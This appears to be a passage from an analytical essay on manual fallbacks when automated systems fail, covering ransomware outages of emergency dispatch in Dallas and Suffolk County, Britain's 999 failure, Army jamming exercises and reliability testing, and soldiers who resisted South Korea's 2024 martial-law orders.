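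Call-takers wrote down the details of each emergency and dispatchers sent crews by radio. This lasted about a week, but the after-action report gives inconsistent end dates. One table lists the dispatch software as restored on 5 May and automated police and fire dispatch as restored on 10 May. According to the text, only basic functions were back by the end of 8 May, with dispatch still manual, and full automation returned on 11 May. The later dates are more credible, because an 8 May update from the City of Dallas (2023) described phone and radio dispatch as still under way. The city was then checking 1,900 mobile devices, 1,600 of them for police, so that none would reinfect the system.

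Other police systems took longer to recover. The city restored its records management system on 12 May, an evidence system on 22 May and a police warrants system on 2 June. On 13 June it was still building a server for its public safety backup site. The attack therefore seems to have hit the electronic backup as well as the main system, a common-mode failure that did not affect paper.

On the second day of the outage, a shop worker found a Dallas officer trying to revive a man who wasn't breathing, and the two took turns. The ambulance they were waiting for never came, but the man survived. Police confirmed to CBS News (*"No ambulance, no sirens"*) that a patrol car took him to hospital 19 minutes after an off-duty officer had asked for medical help.

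That same day, a police spokesperson said that staff had trained for such situations and that response times were unaffected, according to Police Magazine's *Dallas Police "Significantly Impacted" by Ransomware Attack* (2023). Both accounts could be true, since the spokesperson was talking about police and the man was waiting for an ambulance. Ambulances can also be late when the computers are working. But the police probably could not have known their response times so soon, because the software that normally records them was down.

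The Record provides better evidence of harm, reporting that police and ambulances went to the wrong location several times over a period of days. The ransomware had also infected the city's mapping servers, which could explain these errors.

Dallas staff spent 39,590 hours on the repair, about 19 years of full-time work for one person. Outside partners added 1,671 hours. The staff rebuilt or replaced much of the city's equipment, including 1,398 computers and other devices. The council approved $8.5 million for the response, including outside security specialists and identity protection for people whose data the attackers had exposed.

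These figures cover the whole city, so they don't show what a week of paper dispatch costs. The most relevant number would be the extra hours call-takers and dispatchers worked, which the city doesn't seem to have published.

### Suffolk County borrows operators

Suffolk County, on Long Island, gives a better idea of the staffing. It shut down all its computer systems after detecting an attack on 8 September 2022. Newsday reported that the dispatch software returned two weeks later, on 22 September. CNA's "several weeks" probably describes the same outage loosely.

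By the second week, the New York City Police Department (NYPD) was lending the county five extra call operators for each shift, according to Riverhead News-Review's *Ripple effects of ransomware attack against Suffolk County continue*. Dan's Papers (2022) gives a total of ten operators, which would fit two 12-hour shifts a day. Five operators on duty around the clock would add 120 hours of work a day to that of the county's own staff, the runners, and the state troopers who looked up plates and warrants for Suffolk officers.

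A small increase in the time each call takes can create a need on this scale. In an invented example, 100 calls arrive in an hour and each takes three minutes, which keeps five operators busy on average. If writing by hand stretches each call to four and a half minutes, the same calls keep seven or eight operators busy. A centre that is short of staff can follow its paper procedure perfectly and still leave callers waiting.

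Suffolk's police commissioner, Rodney Harrison, called the paper method "our old system" in an NBC New York report. The county could revive it because it had once worked that way, but operators hired since then may never have used it, like the young naval officers who had never held a sextant.

Harrison also said the runners hadn't slowed responses. As in Dallas, this claim came from the police during the outage. The department cited as a success a call from Coram, where a woman was about to give birth. An NYPD officer answered, and the call reached a county fire and rescue dispatcher, who guided the father through the delivery. The call shows that in at least one case borrowed staff could work within the county's procedure.

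Suffolk had a large neighbour whose computers still worked, which not every county has. The state supplied extra firewall protection so the county could restore dispatch before its other systems. Newsday later put the cost of the whole attack at $25.7 million, excluding thousands of hours of overtime. That is about three times the Dallas budget, but the two totals don't cover the same things.

### Suisun City and Vermont, 2026

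The clearest recent example of an attack on dispatch came early on 7 August 2026 in Suisun City, California, which has 30,000 people. Malware disrupted emergency call routing and police and fire dispatch, and the city shut down its entire network, according to CBS News' *Northern California city declares emergency after malware disrupts 911, public safety systems*. The Los Angeles Times' *California city declares a ‘state of emergency’ after cyberattack on computer systems* (2026) reported that the city's dispatchers fell back on the Solano County dispatch centre to take calls.

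An outage in Vermont that November is better documented and affected far more agencies, but officials hadn't confirmed that anyone broke in. Vermont's police share a system called Valcour, which tracks an incident from the first call to its resolution. On 16 November its supplier, CrossWind, warned the state of a possible security threat, and the state took Valcour offline that night, according to *Vermont officials take police dispatch and records system offline* (Flavin, 2026). The system was still offline six days later, according to *A week of tech disruptions explained — sorta* (Valley News, 2026).

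Nearly all of Vermont's police agencies use Valcour, so a single warning to one supplier left almost the whole state without the software. Suffolk's solution would have been less useful here, because the neighbouring police departments had lost the same software. Dispatchers in Windham County went back to paper, radio and telephone. DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026) quotes the sheriff as saying of these methods, "They're just not as efficient." State officials said the outage did not affect emergency responses. Police also kept access to criminal records and national crime databases, which made this outage milder than Suffolk's or Curry County's.

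Officials in Dallas, Suffolk, Suisun City and Vermont chose to switch off at least some of the computers. A paper procedure that works makes that decision easier, because officials don't have to choose between leaving an intruder in the network and leaving callers without help. Response times wouldn't show this benefit of fallback capacity.

Dispatching on paper works only if calls can still reach the dispatch centre. In October 2026 a technical failure in Oakland, California, interrupted all of the centre's phone lines, its internet and its dispatch software at once. The centre had to reroute its calls, according to Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026).

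### Britain's 999 failure

In Britain, a person who dials 999 first reaches an operator at the telecoms company BT, who transfers the call to the police, fire or ambulance service. On Sunday 25 June 2023, a network fault disrupted this service from 6:24 a.m. to 4:56 p.m. BT's system logged operators out and cut off calls, some during the transfer, according to ITV News' *BT fined £17.5 million for 'catastrophic failure' of 999 call system* (2024). For about an hour, nobody could reach an operator.

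The communications regulator Ofcom (2024) found that nearly 14,000 call attempts from 12,392 callers failed. According to ISPreview (2024), the emergency authorities found no confirmed case of serious harm caused directly by the fault. Some harm may have gone undetected, however, because callers who never get through leave little evidence for investigators.

BT had a separate "disaster recovery" platform as a backup, but Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) concluded that the platform's reduced capacity and functions had helped to prolong the incident. BT also lacked clearly defined and tested procedures for identifying a failure, judging its severity and dealing with it. Regular rehearsals would probably have exposed the gaps in these procedures.

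Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million for its poor preparation. The fine would have been £25 million, but BT received a 30% discount for admitting liability and settling. This was a large fine for an untested backup, though regulators can be expected to watch the operator of a public emergency line more closely than an ordinary company.

BT is a useful comparison with Dallas and Suffolk because its operators were available, but callers couldn't reach them reliably and the reserve equipment couldn't do the main system's full job. Suffolk's fallback was slower and took more staff, but the phones and radios it needed still worked. BT's problem was more like Oakland's, but on a national scale.

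### How often dispatch fails, and who is harmed

There doesn't seem to be a reliable national count of dispatch disruptions in the United States. One of the main series covers the whole world and comes from the Public Safety Threat Alliance, a group linked to Motorola Solutions, which sells command-centre systems and security services. Motorola Solutions' *Protecting the Frontline* gives these figures:

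| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cyber incidents affecting public safety organisations | 328 | 382 |

Dispatch software accounted for 66% of the 2025 incidents that affected "mission-critical" technology. That share doesn't apply to all 382 incidents, because many didn't affect such technology and some only took down a public website. Data breaches and attacks that flood a network with traffic produced most of the 17% rise in incidents, so that figure doesn't measure the change in dispatch outages.

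Motorola has an interest in making the threat look large, but the alliance may miss attacks that agencies don't report. The FBI received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, according to Pseftis, but these came from every kind of organisation. The bureau's loss total also generally leaves out the cost of downtime, which matters most to a dispatch centre. Neither count would include every technical failure like Oakland's.

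Even less is known about the effect on people who call for help. Motorola claims in its summary that working on paper significantly hinders emergency response, but doesn't say how many minutes it adds. Police in Dallas and Suffolk claimed there was no delay, also without giving figures. Nobody seems to have published a good comparison of response times or deaths before and during an outage.

A comparison of response times would have to match calls by urgency, time of day and day of the week, and it would need times from the paper period. A department can reconstruct some of these from handwritten sheets or any radio recordings it has, but busy dispatchers may not note every arrival. A change in deaths would be even harder to detect. Most emergency calls don't involve a dying person, so even a large increase in risk could go unnoticed in a county that dispatches on paper for two weeks.

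The best-supported conclusion is that police can keep sending help for a week or two without dispatch software, though crews sometimes go to the wrong place and the centre may need extra staff. It is unknown whether people die as a result.

### Why police recover

Police recover mainly because the dispatch software assigns human officers, who are still on duty when it fails. Each has a car, a radio, legal powers and some knowledge of the district. The department loses some of the information it used to decide where to send them, but it can get part of that back by asking them over the radio.

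The people in the dispatch room can also do a rough version of the software's job, which makes dispatch easier to restore by hand than navigation by the stars. Operators already know what to ask a caller, and they can write the answers on a sheet instead of typing them.

Police can also postpone some of their work, such as taking a report of a stolen bicycle and much of the typing. The soldiers guarding Israel's border with Gaza couldn't do this on 7 October, because the attackers controlled the timing. The attackers also killed many of the soldiers who were supposed to take over from the machines. Ransomware disrupts dispatch computers without injuring officers, but an enemy who combined it with violence in the streets would be much harder to deal with, because the dispatch centre would have to handle its heaviest load of emergencies on paper, its slowest method.

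The recovery is weak evidence of how a police force would cope if machines also responded to calls. Dallas could send a patrol car in place of the missing ambulance because an officer with a car was on the spot.

### When a drone goes instead of a patrol

Drones like Cincinnati's can settle some calls without an officer, for example when the camera shows that a reported fight has ended.

This doesn't weaken the fallback as long as the department keeps its officers. When the drones fail, patrols go back to attending every call, as they did before. The danger comes from cutting patrols to match the work that drones have taken over. If drones settle a share *s* of calls without an officer, and the department cuts patrols by the same share, each remaining officer has 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as many calls when the drones stop:

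| Calls that drones settle | Patrol officers left | Calls per officer when drones stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 times the usual number |
| 50% | 50% | Twice the usual number |
| 80% | 20% | Five times the usual number |

Even the extra work in the first row could be serious. Officers who are busy for 48 minutes of every hour would have no spare time if their work grew by 25%, and calls would start to pile up. The illustration assumes that all calls take equally long, but the calls that drones settle are probably quick for an officer too, which would make the overload smaller.

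Dispatchers can use a paper procedure to send officers to calls, but it can't replace officers the department no longer employs. The department could stop answering minor calls, but it would have to guess which ones were minor because it had relied on drones to assess them.

A whole fleet of drones can also stop at once. A storm might ground them just as calls increase, or a fault might affect every drone of the same model, as the transmission fault did with the Army's Apaches. If the drones get their destinations from the dispatch software, an attack like the one in Dallas could stop them too, unless the operators can enter addresses by hand.

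There is little public evidence on whether departments have planned for this. The closest thing to a cut in patrol staffing is Cincinnati's use of former patrol officers as drone operators. They are still trained officers, so they can return to patrol the day the drones fail if their other skills are current and there are cars for them. A department that hired civilian pilots and stopped replacing retiring patrol officers would lose that reserve without dismissing anyone.

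There doesn't seem to be a published case of a department cutting patrol jobs outright because of drones, or setting a minimum number of patrol officers for days when drones are unavailable. Setting such a minimum would be fairly easy while most departments still have the officers. It could be based on the calls that need a person at the scene, such as an assault in progress, plus a margin for the false alarms that drones normally rule out.

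## Testing whether the fallback works

When attackers got into their computers, Dallas and Suffolk County found out whether their paper procedures worked. An army can find out earlier by attacking its own network in an exercise. The US Army does this at the National Training Center in the California desert, where Beemer saw brigades repeat the same mistakes. Such exercises are good at exposing a weak fallback but much worse at proving that a fallback is reliable, because that takes far more attempts than any brigade gets.

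### A brigade under jamming

A visiting brigade at the centre fights the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, whose permanent job is to play the enemy. The regiment uses real radio jamming, though the bullets are simulated. Breaking Defense, which interviewed current and former officers of the regiment for *‘California jammin’* (2026), reports that its jammers range from backpack units to copies of powerful Russian systems.

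The shooting is scored fairly strictly. Under the National Training Center's *Exercise Operating Procedures* (2025), weapons fire lasers, and soldiers and vehicles carry sensors that register hits. At least one trained observer goes with every company to rule on engagements and coach the unit. Reviews afterward cover what went wrong.

The jammers can't silence a brigade completely. Battalion headquarters and above are getting a new satellite system that is hard to jam, and smaller units can usually step down their PACE plan. But they lose the digital map that shows both sides' positions almost live, and have to rely on noisy radio calls or slow text chat. Commanders then take longer to understand the battle and make decisions. Their units move without coordination, and the opposing force destroys them one at a time.

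The regiment's officers judge their jamming by this last effect. Captain Ethan Christensen, who used to command the squadron with most of the jammers, said success generally means that the visitors commit their forces "in a piecemeal fashion". That is a better measure than whether the backup radio worked, because a brigade can follow its PACE plan, get its messages through and still lose if the messages arrive too late.

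The regiment also uses AI to imitate visiting commanders' voices and give false orders. A brigade that has fallen back on voice radio may be easier to fool this way, because it has no shared map to check a strange order against.

Colonel Kevin Black, who commands the regiment, thinks the remedy depends mostly on people. His soldiers have the same digital maps as everyone else, but they constantly send information over all four levels of their PACE plan. Junior leaders decide when to switch and act without waiting for approval, much like the Ukrainian platoon leaders who need fewer messages. Because the backups are always in use, somebody quickly notices when one breaks. But every extra radio in use gives a real enemy another signal to locate.

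The regiment gets far more practice than its visitors. Captain Jake Thomas, who runs its information warfare section, has fought eight to ten battles a year there for seven years, or 56 to 70 in all. Breaking Defense notes that the Army couldn't practically give every brigade that much practice. The article's main limitation is that its witnesses all come from the opposing force. They give no figures for how much jamming slowed a typical brigade or how many brigades coped well.

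### Jamming that looks like a fault

In May 2026 the Army attacked a whole division's new command network at Ivy Mass, an exercise in Colorado. It used a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 teams that probed the network for weaknesses. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) reports that the opposing force did best when it only degraded the division's links. Soldiers assumed their equipment was malfunctioning, so they spent time troubleshooting and didn't switch on the sensors that could have detected the jamming. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who led the opposing force, said this helped him more than a complete shutdown would have, because a brigade that loses its network entirely looks for workarounds.

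This is a problem for PACE plans with simple triggers. On the card from the Lithuanian scenario, everyone changes method after two missed checks in a row. A link that drops every other message would never set off that trigger, even though it would leave a commander badly informed about the battle. A better trigger would also count delays and lost messages.

The Army knew of the problem about ten years earlier, when Lieutenant General David Mann said in Breaking Defense's *Maps & Jammers* that the first step in training was to get soldiers to realise that an enemy was jamming them. The Army's preparation course then lasted four days at most and had reached about 2,000 soldiers in an active force of 490,000. Training has probably expanded since, but a general at Ivy Mass said that many of the soldiers were facing electronic warfare for the first time in their careers.

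### Why such tests are rare

Live jamming can spread beyond a training area and disrupt civilian GPS. Taggart's *Train as You Fight A Challenging Requirement for GPS*, a commentary by the president of a navigation technology company, describes interference around Dallas-Fort Worth airport in October 2022. The airport closed a runway, and air traffic had to take other routes for nearly two days. In 2017, a new system at an airport in San Angelo, Texas, disrupted civilian GPS for 15 miles around. Neither account blames a military exercise, but a badly contained one could cause similar disruption.

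The law is another obstacle. An officer quoted by the National Guard complained that the US rules on jamming date to 1934 and make realistic training difficult. *The NTC Conducts a Division Level Rotation* (Ross, 2025) explains that the National Training Center can jam GPS because it is large and remote. The Army's test range at White Sands, New Mexico, can also jam GPS. *Army conducts fifth annual Positioning, Navigation and Timing Assessment Experiment* (Winkler, 2023) quotes a soldier there as saying, "This is training I can't recreate at my home station".

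Planners elsewhere have to imitate the effect. Even at Ivy Mass, domestic restrictions ruled out real GPS jamming, so the Army used devices that reproduced it. The U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* describes another device there that simulated electronic warfare on the network. This can still be a good test, because the soldiers' screens go wrong and they have to work out why. White carding, in which planners just tell a unit that the enemy is jamming it, is cheaper, but the unit doesn't have to work out the cause, which the soldiers at Ivy Mass got wrong.

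Exercises are also short. In 2015 the Army planned to extend them from 14 days to 18 (Army Times, *Combat training rotations will increase to 18 days*, 2015), but the centre's 2025 rules again count up to training day 14. The brigade that Beemer praised faced 108 hours of interference, while Russian units in Ukraine lost Starlink for months. In *When GPS Goes Dark*, Hamel (2026) similarly complains that tests of new equipment often rely on scripted episodes when they should expose it to a long loss of GPS and communications. He discloses that he founded a company that works on this problem, but his description fits what happens in training.

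### What readiness reports count

The Pentagon mostly reports readiness by counting working equipment and trained people. Maurer (2026), in *Military Readiness*, summarised years of GAO audits for the Senate. One of the main measures is the mission capable rate, roughly the share of time an aircraft can fly at least one of its missions. The Army's Chinook helicopter missed its goal for this rate every year from fiscal 2015 to 2024.

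These counts are useful because a fallback with no people or equipment will fail, and they can reveal serious gaps. For example, officials told GAO that only two available technicians knew how to do one type of maintenance on the B-2 bomber. But counts of people can mislead. In 2024 GAO found that unreliable data kept the Navy from knowing accurately what skills and experience its crews lacked. And a brigade with all its soldiers and radios may still be unprepared if it has never fought under jamming.

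The Pentagon's work on replacing GPS shows how little it measures performance without the main system. GAO's *GPS Alternatives* (2022) lists several technologies in development, each with its own weakness:

| Alternative to GPS | Accuracy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching camera images to landmarks and terrain | 10 metres | Cloud, and places without landmarks |
| Automatic sightings of stars and satellites | 50 metres | Cloud |
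| Measuring the Earth's magnetic field | 100 metres | Needs magnetic maps, and the vehicle's own electronics interfere |
| Very low frequency radio from the ground | 500 metres | Few transmitters |

The council that oversees work on alternatives to GPS had no objectives or metrics for judging progress, and its recent meetings had concentrated on improving GPS itself. Officials and experts had told GAO in 2021 that the alternatives weren't a priority. The Pentagon agreed to set objectives and metrics and said a lower-level board had already drafted them, but GAO still listed its recommendation to set them as open in November 2025.

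GAO's table gives the accuracy of each device but not how well a brigade would fight with it. Similarly, the Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS* (2026) argues that the Pentagon asks suppliers for particular sensors and algorithms when it should specify how well a drone must perform without GPS. All four alternatives are machines, so even good metrics for them wouldn't show whether a soldier can still find his way with a map.

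A no-notice test in September 2019 showed that a count of ready equipment can overstate readiness. US Transportation Command ordered crews to get 33 reserve cargo ships ready for sea. These ships are kept to move an army overseas and are not a manual fallback, but like one, they sit idle until a crisis. The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019) reports that 27 were ready within five days, just above the 80% target. Six of those had faults that would have delayed a real mission, leaving 21 without such faults.

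gCaptain's *Turbo Activation 19-Plus* explains how the command's own report combined the results. It multiplied the share of the fleet that was ready for tasking (63.9%), the share of activated ships that were ready for sea (81.8%) and the share of those that performed well enough (77.8%). The answer is 40.7%, less than half the goal of 85%. Some faults appeared only when a ship tried to reach full speed. USNS Fisher, for example, couldn't exceed 18 knots because bolts holding a turbocharger had sheared. An inspector counting ships at the pier would have missed that.

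### How many successes prove reliability

Suppose a fallback works with probability *R* each time somebody needs it, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it works in all of *n* trials is *R*ⁿ. Testers who want to show that reliability is at least *R*, with confidence *C*, need enough successes in a row that a fallback with reliability below *R* would rarely have managed them:

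*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, which gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

For 95% reliability at 95% confidence, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the testers need 59 trials without a failure. For 99% reliability at the same confidence, they need 299. If one trial fails, the test for 95% reliability needs 93 trials instead of 59.

The same formula shows how little a short run of successes proves:

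| Successes in a row, with no failures | Reliability shown, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 5% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 33 | At least 91% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

The success of Beemer's brigade counts as one trial, regardless of its length, because the same staff used the same radios throughout. A brigade that visited the desert once a year would need 59 years to show 95% reliability. The opposing force fights about 59 battles in six or seven years, but against a different brigade each time. Its record could provide some evidence about the Army's brigades in general, but very little about any one of them.

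Testers can show that a fallback is unreliable with far fewer tests than they need to show that it is reliable. If each reserve ship had been 95% likely to activate on time, the chance of six or more out of 33 being late would have been below 1%. One exercise was therefore enough to reject that level of reliability, but it would not have been enough to prove it even if all 33 ships had activated on time.

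### How long a broken backup goes unnoticed

The trials formula treats reliability as fixed, but a backup can also break while it sits unused, and nobody notices until the next check or emergency. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* called the condition of the many ships that hadn't been activated recently "a major unknown".

Let λ (lambda) be the average number of hidden failures per year in a working backup, and *T* the number of years between checks. Assume that a failure is equally likely at any moment, that every check finds it, and that repairs are immediate. The chance that the backup has failed by a time *t* after the last check is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where e is about 2.718. Averaging this over the whole interval from 0 to *T* gives the average unavailability, which is the share of time when the backup would fail if somebody needed it:

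Average unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) ÷ (λ*T*)

When λ*T* is small, this is roughly λ*T* ÷ 2. The backup fails on average about halfway between two checks and stays broken for the other half of the interval. With one hidden failure every five years on average, λ is 0.2:

| Time between checks | λ*T* | Average unavailability | Chance that it is broken just before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
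| One month | 0.017 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| One year | 0.2 | 9% | 18% |
| Five years | 1 | 37% | 63% |

The shortcut gives 10% for yearly checks, which is close enough, but 50% for five-yearly ones, which is much too high.

These figures don't account for faults that a check misses, and real checks often miss some. gCaptain's *Turbo Activation* reports that ships in a later exercise again sailed without loading cargo, and that the exercise didn't test whether there were enough sailors to crew the fleet. BT's limited 999 backup could presumably have passed a check that tested only whether it switched on.

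A blind spot of this kind can cancel most of the benefit of frequent checks. Suppose a monthly check finds 80% of failures, and only a full exercise every five years finds the other 20%. Failures the monthly check can find make the backup unavailable about 0.7% of the time. The rest occur at a rate of 0.04 a year and can go unnoticed for up to five years, adding about 9 percentage points. The total is about 10%, or 12 times the figure for a monthly check that finds everything. Running the partial check more often would hardly help, but a full exercise every year would bring the total below 3%.

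### Why people don't fit the model

A soldier's skill with a map fades gradually, so the risk of failure grows with the time since he last practised, whereas the model keeps that risk constant. Failure is also a matter of degree. The brigades in the desert could still communicate, but too slowly.

Exercise results also go out of date because people leave. If a third of a brigade's staff left every year (an invented figure), only about 44% of those who took part in an exercise (two-thirds of two-thirds) would still be there two years later. The result would then mostly reflect the performance of people who had left.

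Checking a generator only reveals its condition, but an exercise should also make the people in it more capable. People can improvise too, as the Dallas police did when they drove a patient to hospital. The model is too pessimistic in this respect, and frequent practice is probably worth more for a human fallback than the formula implies.

Drills announced in advance can make a unit look readier than it is. Johnson (2022), in *56th SBCT completes National Training Center rotation*, describes a brigade of more than 4,500 people that had 13 months to prepare for its month in the desert, a timeline an officer called "less than ideal". The Army has good reasons to give notice, because preparation is valuable training and moving that many people takes planning. But the exercise then measures the brigade at its best, and an enemy may attack when it is less prepared.

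In the model, a backup that its owners check once a year has an 18% chance of being broken just before the check. If the owners know when the inspector is coming and repair it the day before, the inspector will never find it broken, even though it was unavailable for about 9% of the year.

### What a convincing test would include

The first requirement is that the test comes without notice, which the sealift exercise shows a large organisation can manage. A brigade may need to know when to travel, but it doesn't need to know which links will fail or when. The Army has planned to send division headquarters to exercises with their brigades without notice, according to DefenseScoop's *Division headquarters will now accompany brigades to combat training center rotations*. A police department could switch off its dispatch software during an ordinary shift, as long as somebody was ready to turn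 it back on if callers were in danger.

Tests should also account for how long a real failure can last. Suffolk County worked on paper for two weeks, so an hour's drill there would have shown little about tired operators or the need to borrow staff. Running every test for two weeks would be excessive, but an occasional test of several days would show whether the night shift also knows the procedure.

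Full load means the amount of work the fallback would face in a real emergency. Dispatchers should test paper procedures on a busy Saturday night, and cargo ships should be loaded during their tests. Even the National Training Center eases some conditions. Its rules normally limit supply convoys from outside the brigade to two a day, in fixed daytime windows, and the opposing force may not capture the contractors who support them. A real enemy would not follow such rules, and a brigade that had lost its network would have to arrange supplies by hand.

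Finally, somebody outside the organisation should be able to see the results, including how many attempts were made, how many failed and how much slower the work became. Armies can fairly object that a detailed list of weaknesses would help an enemy. DOT&E removed the overall GPS programme from its oversight in July 2025, though it still oversees some parts, and its next reports on two of them will be classified. But Transportation Command published its poor score, and the Navy released the results of its 2018 check of ship officers. After a jamming test, an army could likewise publish how many brigades managed to attack together after losing their main network, while keeping the frequencies secret.

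## Soldiers who held back in South Korea, December 2024

Evidence for the human check, the power of soldiers and police to refuse a ruler, has to come from real orders. An exercise can show whether soldiers are able to work without their network, but not whether they would refuse to drag lawmakers out of a parliament. South Korea has an unusually good record of the orders its soldiers and police received on 3 December 2024, because courts have since heard from many of the people who gave, passed on or resisted them.

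President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly that was blocking his bills, trying to cut his budget and impeaching his officials. At 10:27 p.m. he declared martial law and sent troops to the Assembly. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demanded it, so he had to keep 151 lawmakers from meeting and voting.

### The orders and the responses

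The Constitutional Court's eight justices voted unanimously to remove Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, after examining 16 witnesses (Hong, 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). The verdict, translated in *SPECIAL NOTE*, describes the main orders. Yoon told the commander of the Army's special forces to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, because too few lawmakers seemed to have arrived for a vote. He phoned the national police chief six times, and the chief closed off the compound. The defence minister told the military's counterintelligence commander to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and the party leaders.

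A criminal court found in September 2026 that Yoon also told Lee Jin-woo, who headed the Capital Defense Command, to have lawmakers carried out of the chamber one by one, and that Lee passed the order down (최, 2026, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*). Prosecutors alleged that Yoon had told Lee his troops could shoot if necessary to get in, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law* (2026).

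Several officers and officials refused or stalled. Most of the names below come from *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025), a law professor's tribute to those who resisted, so it covers those who obeyed in less detail.

| Who | What they had to do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang | Let the special forces' helicopters cross Seoul's airspace | Refused three times |
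| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Bring lawmakers out of the Assembly | Told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other military lawyers | Support a seizure of the election commission's servers | Objected that it was illegal |
| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, a lawyer with the 1st Corps | Help set up a joint command room with the police | Reported that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
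| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Help the military arrest people | Did nothing |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Close off the Assembly and arrest lawmakers | Closed it off but arrested nobody |
| Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, 707th Special Missions Group | Lead troops into the Assembly | Broke in through the windows and cut the power |

Colonel Kim Moon-sang's refusals had the most measurable effect. He turned down the first request at 10:46 p.m. because the people asking wouldn't say clearly what the flight was for. Won puts the total delay at 40 minutes. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 11:40 p.m.

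The police chief is hard to classify. Won counts him among those who objected, because he didn't arrest anyone. But the Constitutional Court removed him in December 2025 because he had "actively disrupted" the legislature, Newsday (2025) reported. His officers let soldiers into the compound while keeping lawmakers out, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026). He seems to have ignored the order to make arrests but obeyed the order to control access to the compound, which looked more like ordinary police work.

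Troops also obeyed at the election commission, where they restricted access, took the staff's phones and filmed the computers.

Meanwhile, citizens gathered outside the Assembly and got in the soldiers' way. Some lawmakers climbed over the wall, and others never made it inside. At 1:02 a.m. the 190 who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. The troops withdrew soon afterwards, and Yoon's cabinet lifted martial law at about 4:30 a.m.

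### What the criminal courts have decided so far

Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. His decisive act was sending the army to stop the Assembly from working, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), as the court didn't treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as an insurrection in itself. In September, five senior commanders, including Lee, got between 9 and 18 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Kim Hyun-tae, who led the break-in, got 12 years, as The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) reports.

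Some of this may change. The appeals court will rule on Yoon's life sentence on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). In October a court acquitted two former generals of helping to plan martial law (The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026)). In November the Supreme Court overturned the former prime minister's conviction for aiding it and sent his case back, mainly because prosecutors hadn't proved what he intended, as WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports. The record of where and when the troops moved is much firmer than the evidence of what people knew and intended, which is what the disputes are mostly about.

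### Restraint, bad planning or a fast vote?

The Constitutional Court said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police did little to carry out their orders. In September 2026 the criminal court likewise attributed the lack of direct force to passive field commanders and soldiers, and to citizens. Neither court was trying to measure causes. The criminal court made the point to explain why Lee deserved only limited credit for the lack of violence. The testimony is also suspect, since a soldier who might face prosecution has a strong reason to say he deliberately acted slowly.

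The times are better evidence. The vote came 155 minutes after the declaration and 82 minutes after the helicopters landed. Without Colonel Kim's refusals, the special forces would have had about 122 minutes, so he cut their time by roughly a third. But even 82 minutes should have been enough for them to get from a broken window to the chamber if they had been willing to hurt the people in between. The fast vote therefore can't explain the outcome alone, but it mattered a great deal, because soldiers who stall for an hour or two may not keep stalling until morning, after their superiors have had time to repeat the order or send someone else.

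The main competing explanation is poor planning, and CBS News (2026) calls the attempt a "poorly-planned power grab", but the plotters did have a plan. The counterintelligence commander's notes listed the 14 arrests, the places of detention and the election servers, and the criminal court found that events largely followed the notes. A day in advance, Lee had written down how to seal the Assembly. But the plotters had told very few people about the plan. The police chiefs may have learned of it only that day, and the court found too little evidence that even the general Yoon appointed to run martial law had helped prepare the plan.

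That secrecy caused some of the refusals. Colonel Kim could hardly approve a flight when nobody would explain its purpose. If the plotters had told him beforehand, he might still have refused, or warned somebody. So bad planning and the human check are partly the same explanation. Unlike a ruler who uses drones, one who relies on people and fears they will refuse has to hide his plan from them, and they then carry it out badly.

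The Assembly's 2024 vote to lift martial law was effective because the troops went home when they heard the result. In 1952 the Assembly also passed a resolution to lift martial law, but the president ignored it, according to the constitutional law blog ICONnect.

Yoon's presidential guards did not hold back. In January 2025 they blocked investigators who had come to arrest him, and the investigators succeeded only on a second attempt 12 days later. The Supreme Court has since upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon, partly for using the guards this way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The guards' job was to protect one man, whereas most of the soldiers at the Assembly had joined to defend the country against North Korea.

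### Beijing, 1989

In Beijing, the soldiers' reluctance delayed the use of force by two weeks but didn't prevent it. China's government declared martial law on 20 May 1989 against protesters who had occupied Tiananmen Square. Crowds surrounded the first army columns in the suburbs and argued with the soldiers, who eventually pulled back. On the night of 3 June the army returned with orders to clear the square and fired on people in its way. It killed at least several hundred people, and some estimates run into the thousands.

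Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite formation based near Beijing. In May 1989 he refused to lead it into the city. His superiors replaced him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The army entered Beijing under other officers, and historians blame it for much of the killing on the western approach to Tiananmen Square.

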